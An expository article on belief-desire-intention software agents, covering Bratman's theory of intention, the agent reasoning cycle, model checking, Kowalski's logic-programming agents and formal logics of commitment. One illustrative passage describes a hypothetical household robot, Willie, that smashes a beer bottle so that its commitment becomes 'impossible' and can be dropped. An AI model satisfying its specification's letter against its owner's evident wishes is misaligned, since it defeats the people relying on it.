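# Belief-desire-intention agents: how they choose actions and how their choices can be checked for safety

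## Beliefs, desires, intentions, and what it means to check an agent

A belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, is a computer program that keeps explicit records of what it takes to be true, what it would like to be true and what it has committed to doing, and uses those records to choose its actions. Programmers have written such agents since the 1980s. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, list uses in space shuttle diagnosis, telephone network management and air combat simulation. Their main example is OASIS, a system then on trial at Sydney airport, in which up to seventy or eighty agents at a time used live radar data to work out the landing order for arriving aircraft.

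The design appeals to people who worry about safety because an engineer can read the agent's records to find out why it chose an action. The engineer can sometimes also prove, before running the agent, that it will never choose certain actions. How useful such a proof is depends on exactly what it proves.

A belief is a statement about the agent or the world that the agent holds as true. In a running program, it is a database entry, such as the wind speed at some point on the approach to a runway, and it may be false. Rao and Georgeff avoid the word "knowledge" because a program can rely on assumptions about the accuracy of its sensors, and those assumptions sometimes fail. A desire is a state of the world that the agent would like to be true. Desires can conflict, as when an air traffic system has requests to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and get as much traffic as possible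 over the runway, but cannot do all three.

A goal is a desire that the agent has adopted for pursuit, and an intention is a goal that the agent has committed to, with a chosen way of reaching it. Not all papers use the terms this way. *BDI Agent Architectures*, by De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, uses "goal" and "desire" for the same thing. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, by Agiollo and Omicini (2025), calls any desire that the agent has adopted for pursuit an "intention".

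### Bratman's account of intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that intentions about the future play a role that desires cannot, and that one philosophical tradition leaves them out. That tradition explains intentional action by beliefs and desires alone: someone who raises an arm to hail a cab wants a cab, believes that raising an arm will get one, and acts because of both. Bratman's example, which Michael Wooldridge quotes in the lecture slides *Practical Reasoning Agents*, is a game of basketball. A desire to play this afternoon "must vie with my other relevant desires" before it leads to anything. Once the person intends to play, the matter is settled, and they will normally play when the afternoon comes.

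Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for settling some questions early instead of deciding each thing when the time comes. Deliberation takes time, and there is often too little of it at the moment of action. People also have to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. Suppose a traveller intends to fly home on Sunday evening. The traveller now has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport, and other plans rule out some of the options. The afternoon limousine is out because the traveller has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon. A cab or a bus after the meeting would both work, and the traveller only then weighs speed and convenience against cost. Desires still matter here, but within limits set by earlier intentions.

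Intentions must persist for any of this to help. Bratman holds that it can be reasonable to act on an earlier intention even when the agent would have dropped it on reconsidering. For example, someone on the way to the theatre may find that the tickets cost more than expected, or learn of a string quartet playing nearby. A fresh comparison might favour the quartet, but reconsidering could disrupt other plans that depend on the first decision, and the gain may not justify the disruption. Donald Davidson had taken a looser view, that an intention is "like an interim report" on what now seems best and does not bind the agent once the facts look different.

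Critics have questioned where that hold comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a dilemma for Bratman. If the benefits of being a steady planner count as reasons for each act that steadiness produces, then merely making a foolish decision can create a reason to carry it out. If they do not count, the theory recommends a habit that sometimes leads to irrational acts, on the ground that the habit is beneficial overall. Philosophers still disagree about Bratman's later replies. The dilemma is less of a problem for a software designer. Bratman conjectured that someone who specifies the architecture of a planning machine may be free to justify its habits entirely by their long-run results, unlike a person reflecting on a single choice.

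Bratman, Israel and Pollack had already sketched such an architecture in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). A filter compares each new option with the agent's existing plans and discards the ones that clash, before the agent begins the more demanding work of weighing options. For example, someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch cannot also plan to buy a book with cash, but she can plan to buy it without deciding how to pay, since she may use a credit card. A second component, the override, brings certain clashing options back for consideration so that the agent can respond to threats and unexpected opportunities. The designer has to tune the override so that the agent doesn't deliberate about everything but still reconsiders its plans when changes in its surroundings call for it.

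### One turn of the reasoning cycle

Implemented agents run through these activities in a loop. In the version Wooldridge arrives at, each turn begins with perception. The agent reads its sensors, which usually give it only partial information. OASIS, for example, receives wind readings from some aircraft, at some places and times, and never the whole wind field. The agent then revises its beliefs to take account of the reading. It uses the revised beliefs and its existing intentions to generate options, which are states of the world it could now try to bring about. It deliberates, adopting some of the options as goals. Next it chooses means, a sequence of actions that should bring each goal about, and the goal becomes an intention.

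The agent carries out the first action in the sequence, then reads its sensors again because the world may have changed. It revises its beliefs again. If the intention has succeeded or become impossible, the agent drops it. Otherwise, a separate test determines whether to reconsider the intention. If the agent keeps the intention but the remaining steps no longer suit its new beliefs, it looks for other steps. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) describe essentially the same process from perception to action, although in many of the agents they survey a neural network performs one or more of the stages.

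Deliberation, which settles what state of affairs to pursue, is easily confused with means-end reasoning, which settles how to reach it. OASIS assigns the two tasks to different agents. A sequencer decides on an arrival time for each aircraft, and an agent attached to the aircraft finds a flight path that meets it. The programmers supplied only the most fuel-efficient paths, so the aircraft's agent never considers other physically possible ones, such as flying low at full speed, which might also get the aircraft in on time. Errors in the two stages look different to an observer, because an agent that deliberates badly competently pursues the wrong goal, while one that reasons badly about means pursues the right goal by a route that doesn't lead there.

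Experiments can partly settle how often an agent should reconsider its intentions. Wooldridge reports experiments in which David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared "bold" agents, which never reconsidered an intention before finishing a plan, with "cautious" ones, which reconsidered after every action. The bold agents did well when their surroundings changed slowly, since the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. When the surroundings changed fast, the cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed when an intention could no longer succeed and took advantage of unexpected opportunities. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, objects that the planner's environment plays too small a part in Bratman's theory, and these experiments support that criticism, at least for machines. The OASIS sequencer falls between the bold and cautious agents. It keeps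 to a landing order until all the aircraft have landed or it no longer believes that the next one can meet its arrival time. It does not reconsider the order when the wind changes if every aircraft can still arrive on time.

### Belief, intention, action, outcome

A much simpler agent, which keeps a water tank full by opening and shutting a valve, can fail in four ways. Its belief can be false, as when the float that measures the water sticks and the agent believes the tank is low when it is full. Its intention can be unsafe even when its beliefs are accurate. The agent may correctly believe that a worker is inside cleaning the tank and still intend to fill it, because nobody gave it a reason not to. Its action can be wrong if a programming error sends the command to the wrong valve. Finally, the agent can send the right command and the valve can shut, but water can keep rising through a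 worn seal.

These failures are independent enough that an engineer learns little about one from evidence about the others. Some formal theories of agency link intention to action with an axiom. In Wooldridge's version, if the agent intends to perform an action next, it performs that action next. A programmer can make this true by correctly writing the code that executes actions. But whether opening the valve fills the tank also depends on pumps and pipes, so the program can't guarantee it.

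Yet the agent's choice of means depends on some such connection between opening the valve and a full tank. Bratman and colleagues classify the agent's stock of recipes as a subset of its beliefs about which actions achieve which effects under which conditions. *Incorporating Planning into BDI Systems*, by Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues, likewise counts the agent's expectation that a course of action may lead to a given state among its beliefs. If this is right, the connection between action and result can be false like any other belief. Some agents contain consequence clauses, explicit rules by which a given action under given conditions brings about a given state. Others have only a plan library, a set of ready-made recipes, and the reason a recipe should work may exist only in the mind of the person who wrote it.

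### Specifications, properties and model checking

A specification is a written statement of what a system must do. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification. Validation means showing that the specification captures what people want to happen in the world.

Wooldridge's slides include a story in which verification and validation would give different results. Willie is a household robot. One earlier model wandered off in the middle of a task, and the next delivered a beer after its owner had cancelled the order. The owner tests the latest model by asking for the last beer in the house. Willie fetches the bottle, starts back, then turns around and smashes it. At the plant, Willie explains that its specification allows it to drop a commitment once the commitment is fulfilled or impossible, and that smashing the bottle made this one impossible. Willie would pass verification,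 but its specification would fail validation. Studying the program more closely could not reveal that flaw to someone who didn't already know what people want from a robot fetching a beer.

Rao and Georgeff's hopes for proof depend on a similar condition. Their logic can be used to build agents that show all the desired behaviours and no others, provided that the designers know two things outside the agent: how the environment changes and what behaviour to expect of the system.

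Most requirements in agent specifications are either safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, or liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. Safety properties alone are easy to satisfy, since a tank controller that never opens its valve will never cause a flood. A single bad event shows that an agent has violated a safety property, but no finite period of observation can show that it has violated a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen.

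Logicians write □ for "always" and ◊ for "eventually", so □¬*flood* means "there is never a flood" and ◊*full* means "at some point the tank is full". (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, write G and F instead.) An agent's own goals can take these forms too. De Silva and colleagues describe a goal to achieve something as a condition that holds at some future point, and a goal to maintain something, such as a charged battery, as a condition that holds in every state. The symbols B and I refer to the agent's records. B*full* means that the agent believes, perhaps wrongly, that the tank is full, and I*full* means that it intends the tank to be full.

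Model checking automatically searches every possible run of a finite system for a violation of a stated property. A very small version of the tank controller has three states and starts in Idle.

| State | B*full* | I*full* | Valve | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | false | false | shut | Filling |
| Filling | false | true | open | Filling, Done |
| Done | true | false | shut | Idle |

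The first property to check is the safety property □¬(B*full* ∧ *open*), which means that the agent never believes the tank is full while the valve is open. The checker starts at Idle, follows the arrows to Filling and Done, and finds no state in which both hold. This covers every run, including the endless ones, because every state a run can visit is in the table. In the same way, the checker confirms □(I*full* → *open*), which means that whenever the agent intends the tank to be full, the valve is open.

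The liveness property ◊B*full* fails. The system can go from Filling back to Filling, so it can stay there forever, and the checker returns such a run as a counterexample. The engineer can repair the proof by assuming that filling always ends, which is usually reasonable but depends on the water supply.

Real agents have far more states. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts give more than a billion combinations, so engineers simplify a system before they check it. The proof also leaves out the water level. Suppose the float sticks. Water pours over the rim while the agent, still in Filling, believes that the tank is not full and keeps the valve open. Both safety properties in the proof remain true throughout the flood because they concern only the agent's beliefs and intentions and the position of the valve. To check □¬*flood*, the engineer must add the water level to the states, along with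 rules for how an open valve changes it and how the float responds. If those rules are wrong, the proof will apply to a tank that behaves differently from the real one. It therefore matters whether a check of a BDI agent covers what the agent believes, what it intends, what it does, or what happens as a result.

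## An agent written as clauses: deriving actions from desires and their consequences

*Computational Logic and Human Thinking* (Kowalski, 2010) describes an agent in which the connection between an action and its result is a line of text that an engineer can read and correct. The agent uses logic programming, in which a program is a list of statements and running it means drawing conclusions from them.

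The agent's beliefs are clauses of the form "conclusion if conditions". A fact is a clause with no conditions. Its goals are constraints, statements that the agent tries to make true or keep true. Its actions are assumptions. For example, the agent may assume "I press the alarm button", provided it then presses the button.

Kowalski uses "goal" broadly. "If there is an emergency then I get help" is a maintenance goal, which is permanent. When the agent notices smoke and concludes that there is an emergency, this goal produces a specific one, to get help now. "If you steal then false" is a prohibition, because the only way to keep it true is not to steal. *The Observation-Thought-Decision-Action Cycle*, a page from a philosophy course, fits this scheme into the belief-desire-intention loop. The specific goals function like desires, and the one the agent chooses to pursue becomes its intention.

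### From a goal back to an action

Kowalski's main example is Aesop's fable of the fox and the crow. The crow sits in a tree with some cheese, which the fox below wants. She believes that the crow has the cheese, and she has three general beliefs:

- an animal has an object if it is near the object and picks it up;
- the fox is near the cheese if the crow has it and sings;
- the crow sings if the fox praises it.

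Backward reasoning starts from the desired conclusion and looks for a clause with that conclusion. "The fox has the cheese" is the conclusion of the first clause, so the fox needs to be near the cheese and pick it up. She can pick it up herself, but she will only be near it if the crow has it and sings. She already believes that the crow has the cheese, and by the third clause the crow will sing if she praises it, which she can also do. Her plan is to praise the crow and then pick up the cheese.

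Kowalski notes that these steps also prove that the fox will get the cheese if her actions succeed and her beliefs are true. He writes that only a "Logic Extremist" would see no difference between having the plan and having the cheese. The second belief combines several assumptions, including that the fox is under the tree, that the crow's beak will open and that gravity will make the cheese fall. If a branch catches the cheese on the way down, the plan fails even though the derivation is correct.

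### From an action forward to its consequences

Backward reasoning uses only the clauses that lead to the goal, so it can miss an action's other results. The agent therefore also reasons forward, supposing that it has performed a candidate action and deriving what follows. In Kowalski's example, John wants to be more intelligent and finds two ways to do it, becoming more logical or taking intelligence-enhancing drugs. Reasoning forward from the drugs, he concludes that he may suffer irreversible brain damage, so he chooses to become more logical. He can foresee this risk only because he already has a clause connecting the drugs with brain damage.

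Kowalski notes that classical planning programs commonly ignore the unintended consequences of actions. (Whether an agent that foresees a side effect also intends it is a question for logics of intention, and some robots predict outcomes by simulation instead of by clauses.)

If forward reasoning from an action reaches "false", the action violates a prohibition and the agent drops it. The agent can choose among the remaining candidates using decision theory, which weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. Kowalski gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry while carrying one is worth 1, staying dry without one is worth 2, and getting wet is worth −8. If the probability of rain is P, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of −8P + 2(1 − P), which is 2 − 10P. Taking it is better when the chance of rain is above 10%. Agents usually lack the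 figures or the time for these calculations, so Kowalski expects them to rely mostly on rules of thumb, such as taking an umbrella when there are dark clouds.

In *Prospective Logic Agents*, Pereira and Lopes describe a working system, ACORDA, that follows much the same order. It reasons backward from its active goals to the assumptions that might satisfy them, then forward from each combination of assumptions to its consequences, and finally compares the results. Since each assumption can be included or left out, twenty of them give more than a million combinations. To limit the number, ACORDA considers only the assumptions on which its current goals depend and discards those that don't suit the situation. Pereira and Lopes suggest that agents with responsible tasks may also need fixed precepts that hold regardless of the calculated values, but they leave those precepts to other work.

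### A minimal formal version

For a single action and a single step, a few definitions are enough. Let B be everything the agent believes, both facts and clauses, and let D be the set of states it desires. A consequence clause has the form

*s* ← *a* ∧ *c*₁ ∧ … ∧ *c*ₙ

which means that the state *s* will come about if the agent performs the action *a* while the conditions *c*₁ to *c*ₙ hold.

- An action is **desirable** if B contains a consequence clause that leads from it to a state in D, and the agent believes all the conditions of that clause.
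- An action is **feasible** if the agent believes all of the action's preconditions.
- The **candidates** are the actions that are both desirable and feasible.

Conditions and preconditions are easy to mix up. Having gas is a precondition of lighting a portable heater, because the agent can't light it without gas. The heater being in the bedroom is a condition of the clause under which lighting it warms the bedroom. The agent could light the heater in the hall, but the bedroom would stay cold.

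This is a simplification of Kowalski's agent. It ignores time and looks only one step ahead. No single clause leads from praising the crow to getting the cheese, so it does not count praising the crow as desirable. Kowalski's agent chains clauses together, and if a condition doesn't yet hold, the agent can try to make it true.

The full version is an abductive logic program, which consists of a set P of clauses, a set O of statements that the agent may assume without deriving them, including its own actions, and a set IC of constraints. Given a goal G, the agent looks for a set Δ of assumptions such that G and all the constraints are true in the minimal model of P and Δ together. The minimal model is the smallest set of facts that makes every clause true, so anything that does not follow from the clauses and the assumptions is false in it.

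Kowalski's lecture slides *Computational Logic, Human Thinking and Action* give a small example. An agent observes smoke at time 1. It believes that fire causes smoke, that fire is a threat, that pressing the alarm gets help and that getting help eliminates the threat. Its goal is to eliminate or escape any threat. Here Δ contains two assumptions, which the agent finds by the same kind of search. The first, that there is a fire at time 1, explains the smoke. The second, that the agent presses the alarm at time 2, is its plan for dealing with the threat.

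Kowalski states a soundness theorem for the basic case, in which the clauses contain no variables and no negation. Whenever the procedure ends successfully with some Δ, the goal and the constraints are true in the minimal model. This guarantee is limited to the minimal model, which represents the world according to the agent's own clauses. The slides similarly describe the agent's task as making its goals true "in the world as seen through its beliefs".

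### The gas heater

Suppose a household agent desires a warm bedroom. It can close the window or light a portable gas heater. It believes that the window is open, that the sun is shining in, that the heater is in the bedroom and that the heater has gas. It also has two consequence clauses and a prohibition:

1. the bedroom becomes warm if the agent closes the window and the sun is shining in;
2. the bedroom becomes warm if the agent lights the heater and the heater is in the bedroom;
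3. if the agent lights the heater and carbon monoxide collects in the bedroom, then false.

The agent starts with the desired state, "the bedroom becomes warm", which matches the conclusion of clause 1. That clause contains an action, closing the window, and a condition, that the sun is shining in. The agent believes the condition holds, so closing the window is desirable. It also believes the action's precondition, that the window is open, so the action is feasible and becomes a candidate.

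Clause 2 likewise leads back to lighting the heater, provided the heater is in the bedroom. The agent believes that the heater is in the bedroom and has gas, so lighting it is also a candidate.

The agent now has three plans to compare: close the window, light the heater, or do both. Suppose its designer has told it to prefer whichever plan warms the room soonest. Doing both is fastest, so the agent will choose that plan if it breaks no prohibition. Lighting the heater meets the first condition of the prohibition, so the agent has to check whether carbon monoxide will collect. It finds no clause with that conclusion, and Kowalski's procedure treats a conclusion of this sort as false when no clause for it exists. The plan therefore doesn't break the prohibition, and the agent closes the window and lights the heater.

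A gas flame that runs short of fresh air burns incompletely and gives off carbon monoxide, which has no colour or smell and can kill. Someone who checked the agent's derivation afterwards would find nothing wrong with it. Both consequence clauses it used were true, and the bedroom did become warm. Its only false conclusion was that no carbon monoxide would collect, which it drew because it had no clause implying otherwise. Classical logic doesn't allow that step, but Kowalski's logic does, because it counts whatever the agent can't derive as false. The agent could therefore prove that it was complying with its program's prohibition against carbon monoxide.

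One more clause changes the result:

4. carbon monoxide collects in the bedroom if the heater is burning there and the window is closed.

The agent reasons the same way as before, but forward reasoning from the combined plan now leads to carbon monoxide and then to "false", so it rejects the plan. It can still close the window or light the heater, but not both.

### A stricter test for actions

The minimal definition lets an action through on the strength of one good result. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Rhetorical Structure Theory-based descriptions of observed behaviour*, use a stricter definition. An action A is desired when

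∃p (p ∈ PosEffects(A) ∧ Desired(p))
∧ ¬∃q (q ∈ PosEffects(A) ∧ Undesired(q))
∧ ¬∃r (r ∈ NegEffects(A) ∧ Desired(r))

PosEffects(A) is the set of statements that become true immediately after action A, and NegEffects(A) is the set that stop being true. A desired action adds something desired, adds nothing undesired and removes nothing desired. A statement is undesired if it prevents something desired from happening later when it is true.

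The definition serves a different purpose from Kowalski's. Botelho and colleagues want a program to observe its own or another agent's behaviour and describe what the actor seems to want. They do not use the definition to choose actions, though a designer could use it to filter them.

The stricter definition would sometimes filter actions better than the minimal one. Suppose the household agent desires fresh air as well as warmth, and has a record that closing the window cuts off fresh air. Closing the window is still desirable under the minimal definition, because it warms the room, but not under the stricter one, because it removes something the agent desires.

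The drawback is that the filter cannot compare a small loss with a large gain. If the agent also desires a full gas cylinder, and its records show that lighting the heater ends that state, it will never light the heater, however cold the room gets. A decision-theoretic agent could light the heater if it valued the warmth more than the gas.

The stricter definition would not have prevented the poisoning in the original example, because it depends on the same kind of list, which omitted carbon monoxide. The definition covers only immediate effects, so even a complete list of them might leave out the gas, which builds up over time. It also applies to each action separately, so the window and heater actions could each satisfy it in turn. Learning the effects by observation, as Botelho and colleagues propose, might not help either. They assume that every behaviour the program observes achieves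 its actor's goal, so the observed uses of the heater may include no poisonings.

### How a consequence clause can fail

The simplest failure comes from a false clause. For example, a programmer writes that turning a heater's dial clockwise raises the heat, when on this heater it lowers it. The agent turns the dial clockwise and the room stays cold. Kowalski points out that an agent can detect this error if it monitors its goals as well as its actions. When the actions succeed but the goal fails, some belief connecting them must be false, and the agent can try to find and correct it.

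Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues (2008), in *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents*, build related checks into a larger agent, KGP (knowledge, goals and plan), on the same logical foundations. One component of the agent works out an action's preconditions and another works out its effects. Before acting, the agent can use its sensors to check whether the preconditions hold, and afterwards it can check whether some of the known effects have appeared. In one example, a businessman's handheld device plans to buy a plane ticket from Madrid to Denver online. Before trying to buy, it checks whether it has an internet connection and whether anyone sells Denver tickets online.

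Neither kind of monitoring catches a missing clause about harm. After the household agent shuts the window and lights the heater, the room warms as expected and the goal is achieved, so nothing prompts the agent to revise its beliefs. Kowalski mentions programs that learn better clauses from cases that confirm or refute the old ones, but here the first informative case could be a death. A missing clause about a benefit is usually less serious. An agent with no clause about drawing the curtains never derives that action, and the room loses a little more heat.

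A clause can also have conditions that are too weak. Clause 2 requires only that the heater be in the bedroom. It holds on most days, but fails when someone has left the door open on a freezing night. A clause with exceptions is strictly false, but it can pass many tests before it fails, and adding a condition can repair it. Clause 4 has a more dangerous flaw. It predicts carbon monoxide only when the window is closed, although a badly faulty heater may produce a harmful amount with the window slightly open.

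Finally, clauses can each be true and still lead to harm together. Closing the window on a sunny day warms the room, and so does lighting the gas heater. An engineer could test each action alone, find it harmless, and still have an agent that poisons someone by doing both. An agent with twenty possible actions has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even ignoring order and timing. A person who knows about gas heaters will spot the dangerous pair at once, but someone has to have that knowledge and write it down.

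### Why the list is never complete

Writing more clauses helps, but the work doesn't end, partly because of the long-standing frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004) defines it, for AI researchers, as the challenge of representing an action's effects in logic without also listing many obvious non-effects. Lighting the heater, for example, doesn't move the bed, repaint the walls or stop the rain. With twenty actions and a hundred facts, a programmer might need nearly two thousand such statements.

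An early answer was a general rule that a fact survives an action unless the action ends it. Kowalski shows why this still takes a lot of computation. To establish that it is raining at the end of the fox's story, given that it was raining at the beginning, the agent has to apply the rule once for every action in between. A real agent would have to apply it for everything that had happened anywhere in the world. Kowalski prefers the event calculus, in which a fact holds now if some earlier event brought it about and no event since has ended it. The agent then needs to look only at events that start or stop rain.

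According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the technical problem is "more-or-less solved". The solution gives a concise way to write down what stays the same, but an agent that uses it can still reach false conclusions. Suppose that someone aired the bedroom this morning, which made the air safe to breathe. The household agent looks for a later event that made the air unsafe, finds no clause by which the heater could have done so, and concludes that the air is still safe. It would conclude this even if the heater had in fact made the air unsafe.

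The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs in order to work. The heater needs gas to light, but it also needs an open valve, a dry igniter, an unbent pipe, and so on indefinitely. Similarly, Kowalski's fox believes that an animal can pick up anything it is near. Kowalski acknowledges that this belief leaves out the object's weight and size.

The usual remedy is a default. In Kowalski's standard example, John can fly if he is a bird and is not abnormal, and the agent assumes he is not abnormal unless it can derive otherwise. The household agent could likewise assume that a heater works unless it can derive a fault. This keeps the main clause short and lets programmers add exceptions as they learn of them, but the agent will assume that a faulty heater works if no listed exception covers the fault.

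The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. Praising the crow affects the crow directly, but the fox cares about what follows: the crow sings, its beak opens and the cheese falls. Programmers can avoid listing every remote result by writing general laws and letting the agent chain them together. The agent then needs to have the right laws and follow them far enough.

Kowalski's treatment of killing illustrates the second difficulty. A rule against any action that causes a death might require an agent to follow an arbitrarily long chain of inferences. He recommends a simpler rule, against actions that bring about a death directly, in one step, because people can apply it quickly. But lighting the heater starts a flame, the flame produces carbon monoxide in a closed room, and the carbon monoxide kills. An agent with clauses for every one of those steps could light the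 heater without breaking the one-step rule. Kowalski accepts that hard cases will remain. A computer could follow longer chains than a person in a hurry, but its designer still has to decide where it should stop.

These problems also compound one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia's current entry says that a full solution to the frame problem must handle simultaneous actions and indirect ramifications, and the heater case involves a combination of actions and an indirect effect.

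In his slides, Kowalski advises making better decisions by judging whether the beliefs behind a plan are true, and then looking for other relevant beliefs. A person can look for them by asking a neighbour or reading the label on the heater. The household agent can do something similar only if its designer has prepared for it. For instance, the designer could include "carbon monoxide is collecting" among the statements that the agent may suppose without deriving them, and have the agent consult a detector whenever it considers lighting the heater. This works because the designer anticipated carbon monoxide, but an agent that had to rule out every conceivable harm before acting would never light the heater.

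## Logics of intention: what a rational agent must and need not intend

An agent can follow its clauses correctly and still deliberate badly, for instance by giving up a goal for no reason or committing to something it believes impossible. Around 1990, researchers began to define correct deliberation in logic. Their axioms set out which combinations of beliefs, goals and intentions a rational agent can hold, and when it may drop an intention, but do not help it find a plan.

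A recurring example in this work is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt. The simplest logics of intention imply that the patient also intends the pain. This seems wrong, because the patient would happily accept a painless filling.

### Possible worlds

These logics usually define belief using possible worlds, each of which is one complete way things could be. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Suppose the patient knows that the appointment is today but not whether the dentist is running late. The appointment is today in every world that fits the patient's beliefs, but the dentist is late in only some of them, so the patient believes that the appointment is today and has no belief either way about the delay. Goals and intentions have their own sets of worlds, and an agent intends whatever is true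 in all of its intention worlds.

Under this definition, the agent believes every logical truth, because logical truths hold in every world. It also believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Logicians call this logical omniscience, and no person or program has it. Intentions have the same defect, because the agent also intends every logical truth.

### The persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), set out the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. In their logic, a world is a single line of events from the past into the future. They take belief and choice as basic and define intention in terms of them, which Meyer and colleagues find surprising because Bratman had argued that intention cannot be reduced to other attitudes.

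Written with C for what the agent chooses, a slightly simplified version of their definition is:

AGOAL *p* = C◊*p* ∧ B¬*p*

PGOAL *p* = AGOAL *p* ∧ (AGOAL *p* until (B*p* ∨ B□¬*p*))

The first line defines an achievement goal, which means the agent wants *p* to be true at some point and believes that *p* is false now. The second defines a persistent goal, which is an achievement goal that the agent keeps until it believes that *p* is true or never will be. An intention is a persistent goal together with the agent's belief that it will bring *p* about by some action of its own.

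The original definition also lets the agent drop a goal for some further, unspecified reason. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb the wall, but then another student opens the door. Climbing the wall is now pointless, even though it is still possible and the student hasn't done it.

The standard definition lets an agent drop a goal when it believes the goal has been achieved or is impossible. Because these beliefs can be false, a tank controller can comply with the definition and still leave the tank empty if a stuck float makes it believe the tank is full.

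### Singh's objections

Cohen and Levesque proved that under certain conditions an agent's persistent goals come true. Munindar Singh objected in 1992 that none of these conditions requires the agent to do anything. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) describes this objection and two others, and proposes a repair.

Suppose an agent has a persistent goal that a cold bedroom be warm. The theorem assumes that the agent will not keep the goal forever, will not come to believe the goal impossible, and is "competent" about warmth, meaning that it believes the room is warm only when it is. By definition, the agent can drop the goal only once it believes that the room is warm or never will be. The assumptions exclude the second belief, so the agent will eventually believe that the room is warm, and since it is competent, the room will be warm. The proof is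 valid, but it does not require the agent to do anything to warm the room. Its assumptions can all be true only in a world where the room somehow warms up.

Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents do not procrastinate forever. Unless the agent comes to believe its goal is impossible, it will eventually form a stronger kind of intention, which includes the belief that a particular action it is now taking will bring the goal about. If that belief is true, the goal comes true as a result of something the agent does. This is an improvement, but the theorem now assumes that the belief is true, which is what an engineer most needs to check. The belief that lighting the heater will warm the bedroom, for example, is effectively a consequence clause, and the theorem guarantees nothing if it is false.

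Singh's second objection was that Cohen and Levesque's theory does not let an agent intend to do the same thing twice in a row. They define an intention to act as a persistent goal of having just done the action, and an agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is not yet true. A lumberjack who has just swung an axe therefore can't intend to swing it again. The repair is to attach an expected result to each action. The second swing should produce a deeper cut than the first, so the lumberjack can intend it as a different action.

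The third objection concerns people who do two things at once. The original definition requires the agent to believe, before it starts, that it is about to carry out the exact sequence of actions that fulfils its intention. Someone cooking dinner and doing the laundry rarely knows in advance when they will leave the stove to empty the washing machine. Creel and colleagues therefore add a weak form of intention, which commits the agent to a result without requiring a complete plan.

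An example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows a drawback of the weak form. A man driving to his uncle's house to kill him is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Cohen and Levesque's definition correctly implies that he did not do what he intended. Under the revised theory, the accident fulfils his weak intention, although he could not have had a strong intention to kill his uncle that way.

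### Choices and commitments in branching time

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goals. It replaces the single line of events with a tree that has one past and many possible futures. The branches represent the agent's choices. When the agent is unsure about the facts, it considers several trees possible.

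In these trees, a result is "optional" if it happens on at least one path from the present, and "inevitable" if it happens on all of them. The logic also distinguishes between actions that succeed, actions that fail, and actions that never take place. For example, a thief who robs a bank, one who tries and fails, and one who stays at home all leave the world in different states.

Rao and Georgeff link the three attitudes by requiring that every tree the agent believes possible contain a goal tree, which is the same tree with some branches cut away, and that every goal tree contain an intention tree. An agent can therefore have the goal of reaching a state only if it believes that some path leads there, and can intend to reach the state only if that is also one of its goals. They also adopt the axiom that an agent performs any single basic action it intends to do next, so the agent will attempt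 the action but may fail.

Logics that represent time as a single line of events can run into the "Little Nell" problem. A rescuer intends to save Nell from mortal danger and is confident of succeeding. The rescuer concludes that she will be safe, and so drops the intention. In a branching logic, the rescuer believes only that some path leads to her safety. She may die on the other paths, so the rescuer still has a reason to act.

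Rao and Georgeff then define three strategies for keeping an intention. The table applies them to an agent that intends to warm a bedroom.

| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | The only heater breaks for good | The owner cancels the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | keeps trying | keeps trying |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success possible | stops once it believes the room can't become warm | keeps trying |
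| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | stops once it believes the room can't become warm | stops, if cancelling removes the goal |

In symbols, single-minded commitment is:

I(inevitable ◊*p*) → inevitable (I(inevitable ◊*p*) until (B*p* ∨ ¬B(optional ◊*p*)))

Willie, the robot that smashed the beer bottle, complied with this formula because the formula does not forbid an agent from making its own goal impossible to achieve. An open-minded agent is easier to call off, but only if its owner's instruction changes its goals.

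Another axiom requires every intention to end at some point. A blindly committed agent must therefore eventually believe that it has succeeded, because it has no other way to stop. Rao and Georgeff point out that the proof of this result never uses the axiom connecting intention with action, a weakness that closely resembles Singh's first objection. They prove a better version for an agent that performs only intentional actions and keeps its beliefs about their results, which they think reasonable "in a world free of surprises". Even then, the agent only comes to believe that it has succeeded. To prove that it really succeeds, they have to assume that its beliefs are true, including those about the future, and they concede that real agents often cannot meet that standard.

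### The dentist's patient

The problem of the filling arises when a logic selects an agent's intention worlds from the worlds the agent believes possible. The patient believes that fillings always hurt, so a filling brings pain in every world the patient considers possible. If the patient has a filling in all the intention worlds, then the patient is also in pain in all of them, and therefore intends the pain by the definition of intention.

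Cohen and Levesque face a version of this difficulty because they require the worlds an agent chooses to be among those it believes possible. Anything the agent believes inevitable, such as tomorrow's sunrise, is therefore part of what it chooses. But in their theory, an agent intends something only if it is a persistent goal. The patient might later read about a new anaesthetic, stop believing that fillings hurt, and drop the goal of pain while keeping the goal of a filling. In that case, pain was never a persistent goal, so the patient never intended it.

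Rao and Georgeff object that this defence depends on the patient changing their mind. It does not cover a patient who will always believe that fillings hurt, even though that patient wants the pain no more than anyone else does. Creel and colleagues, whose revised theory relies on the same defence, admit that it works "for the wrong reasons".

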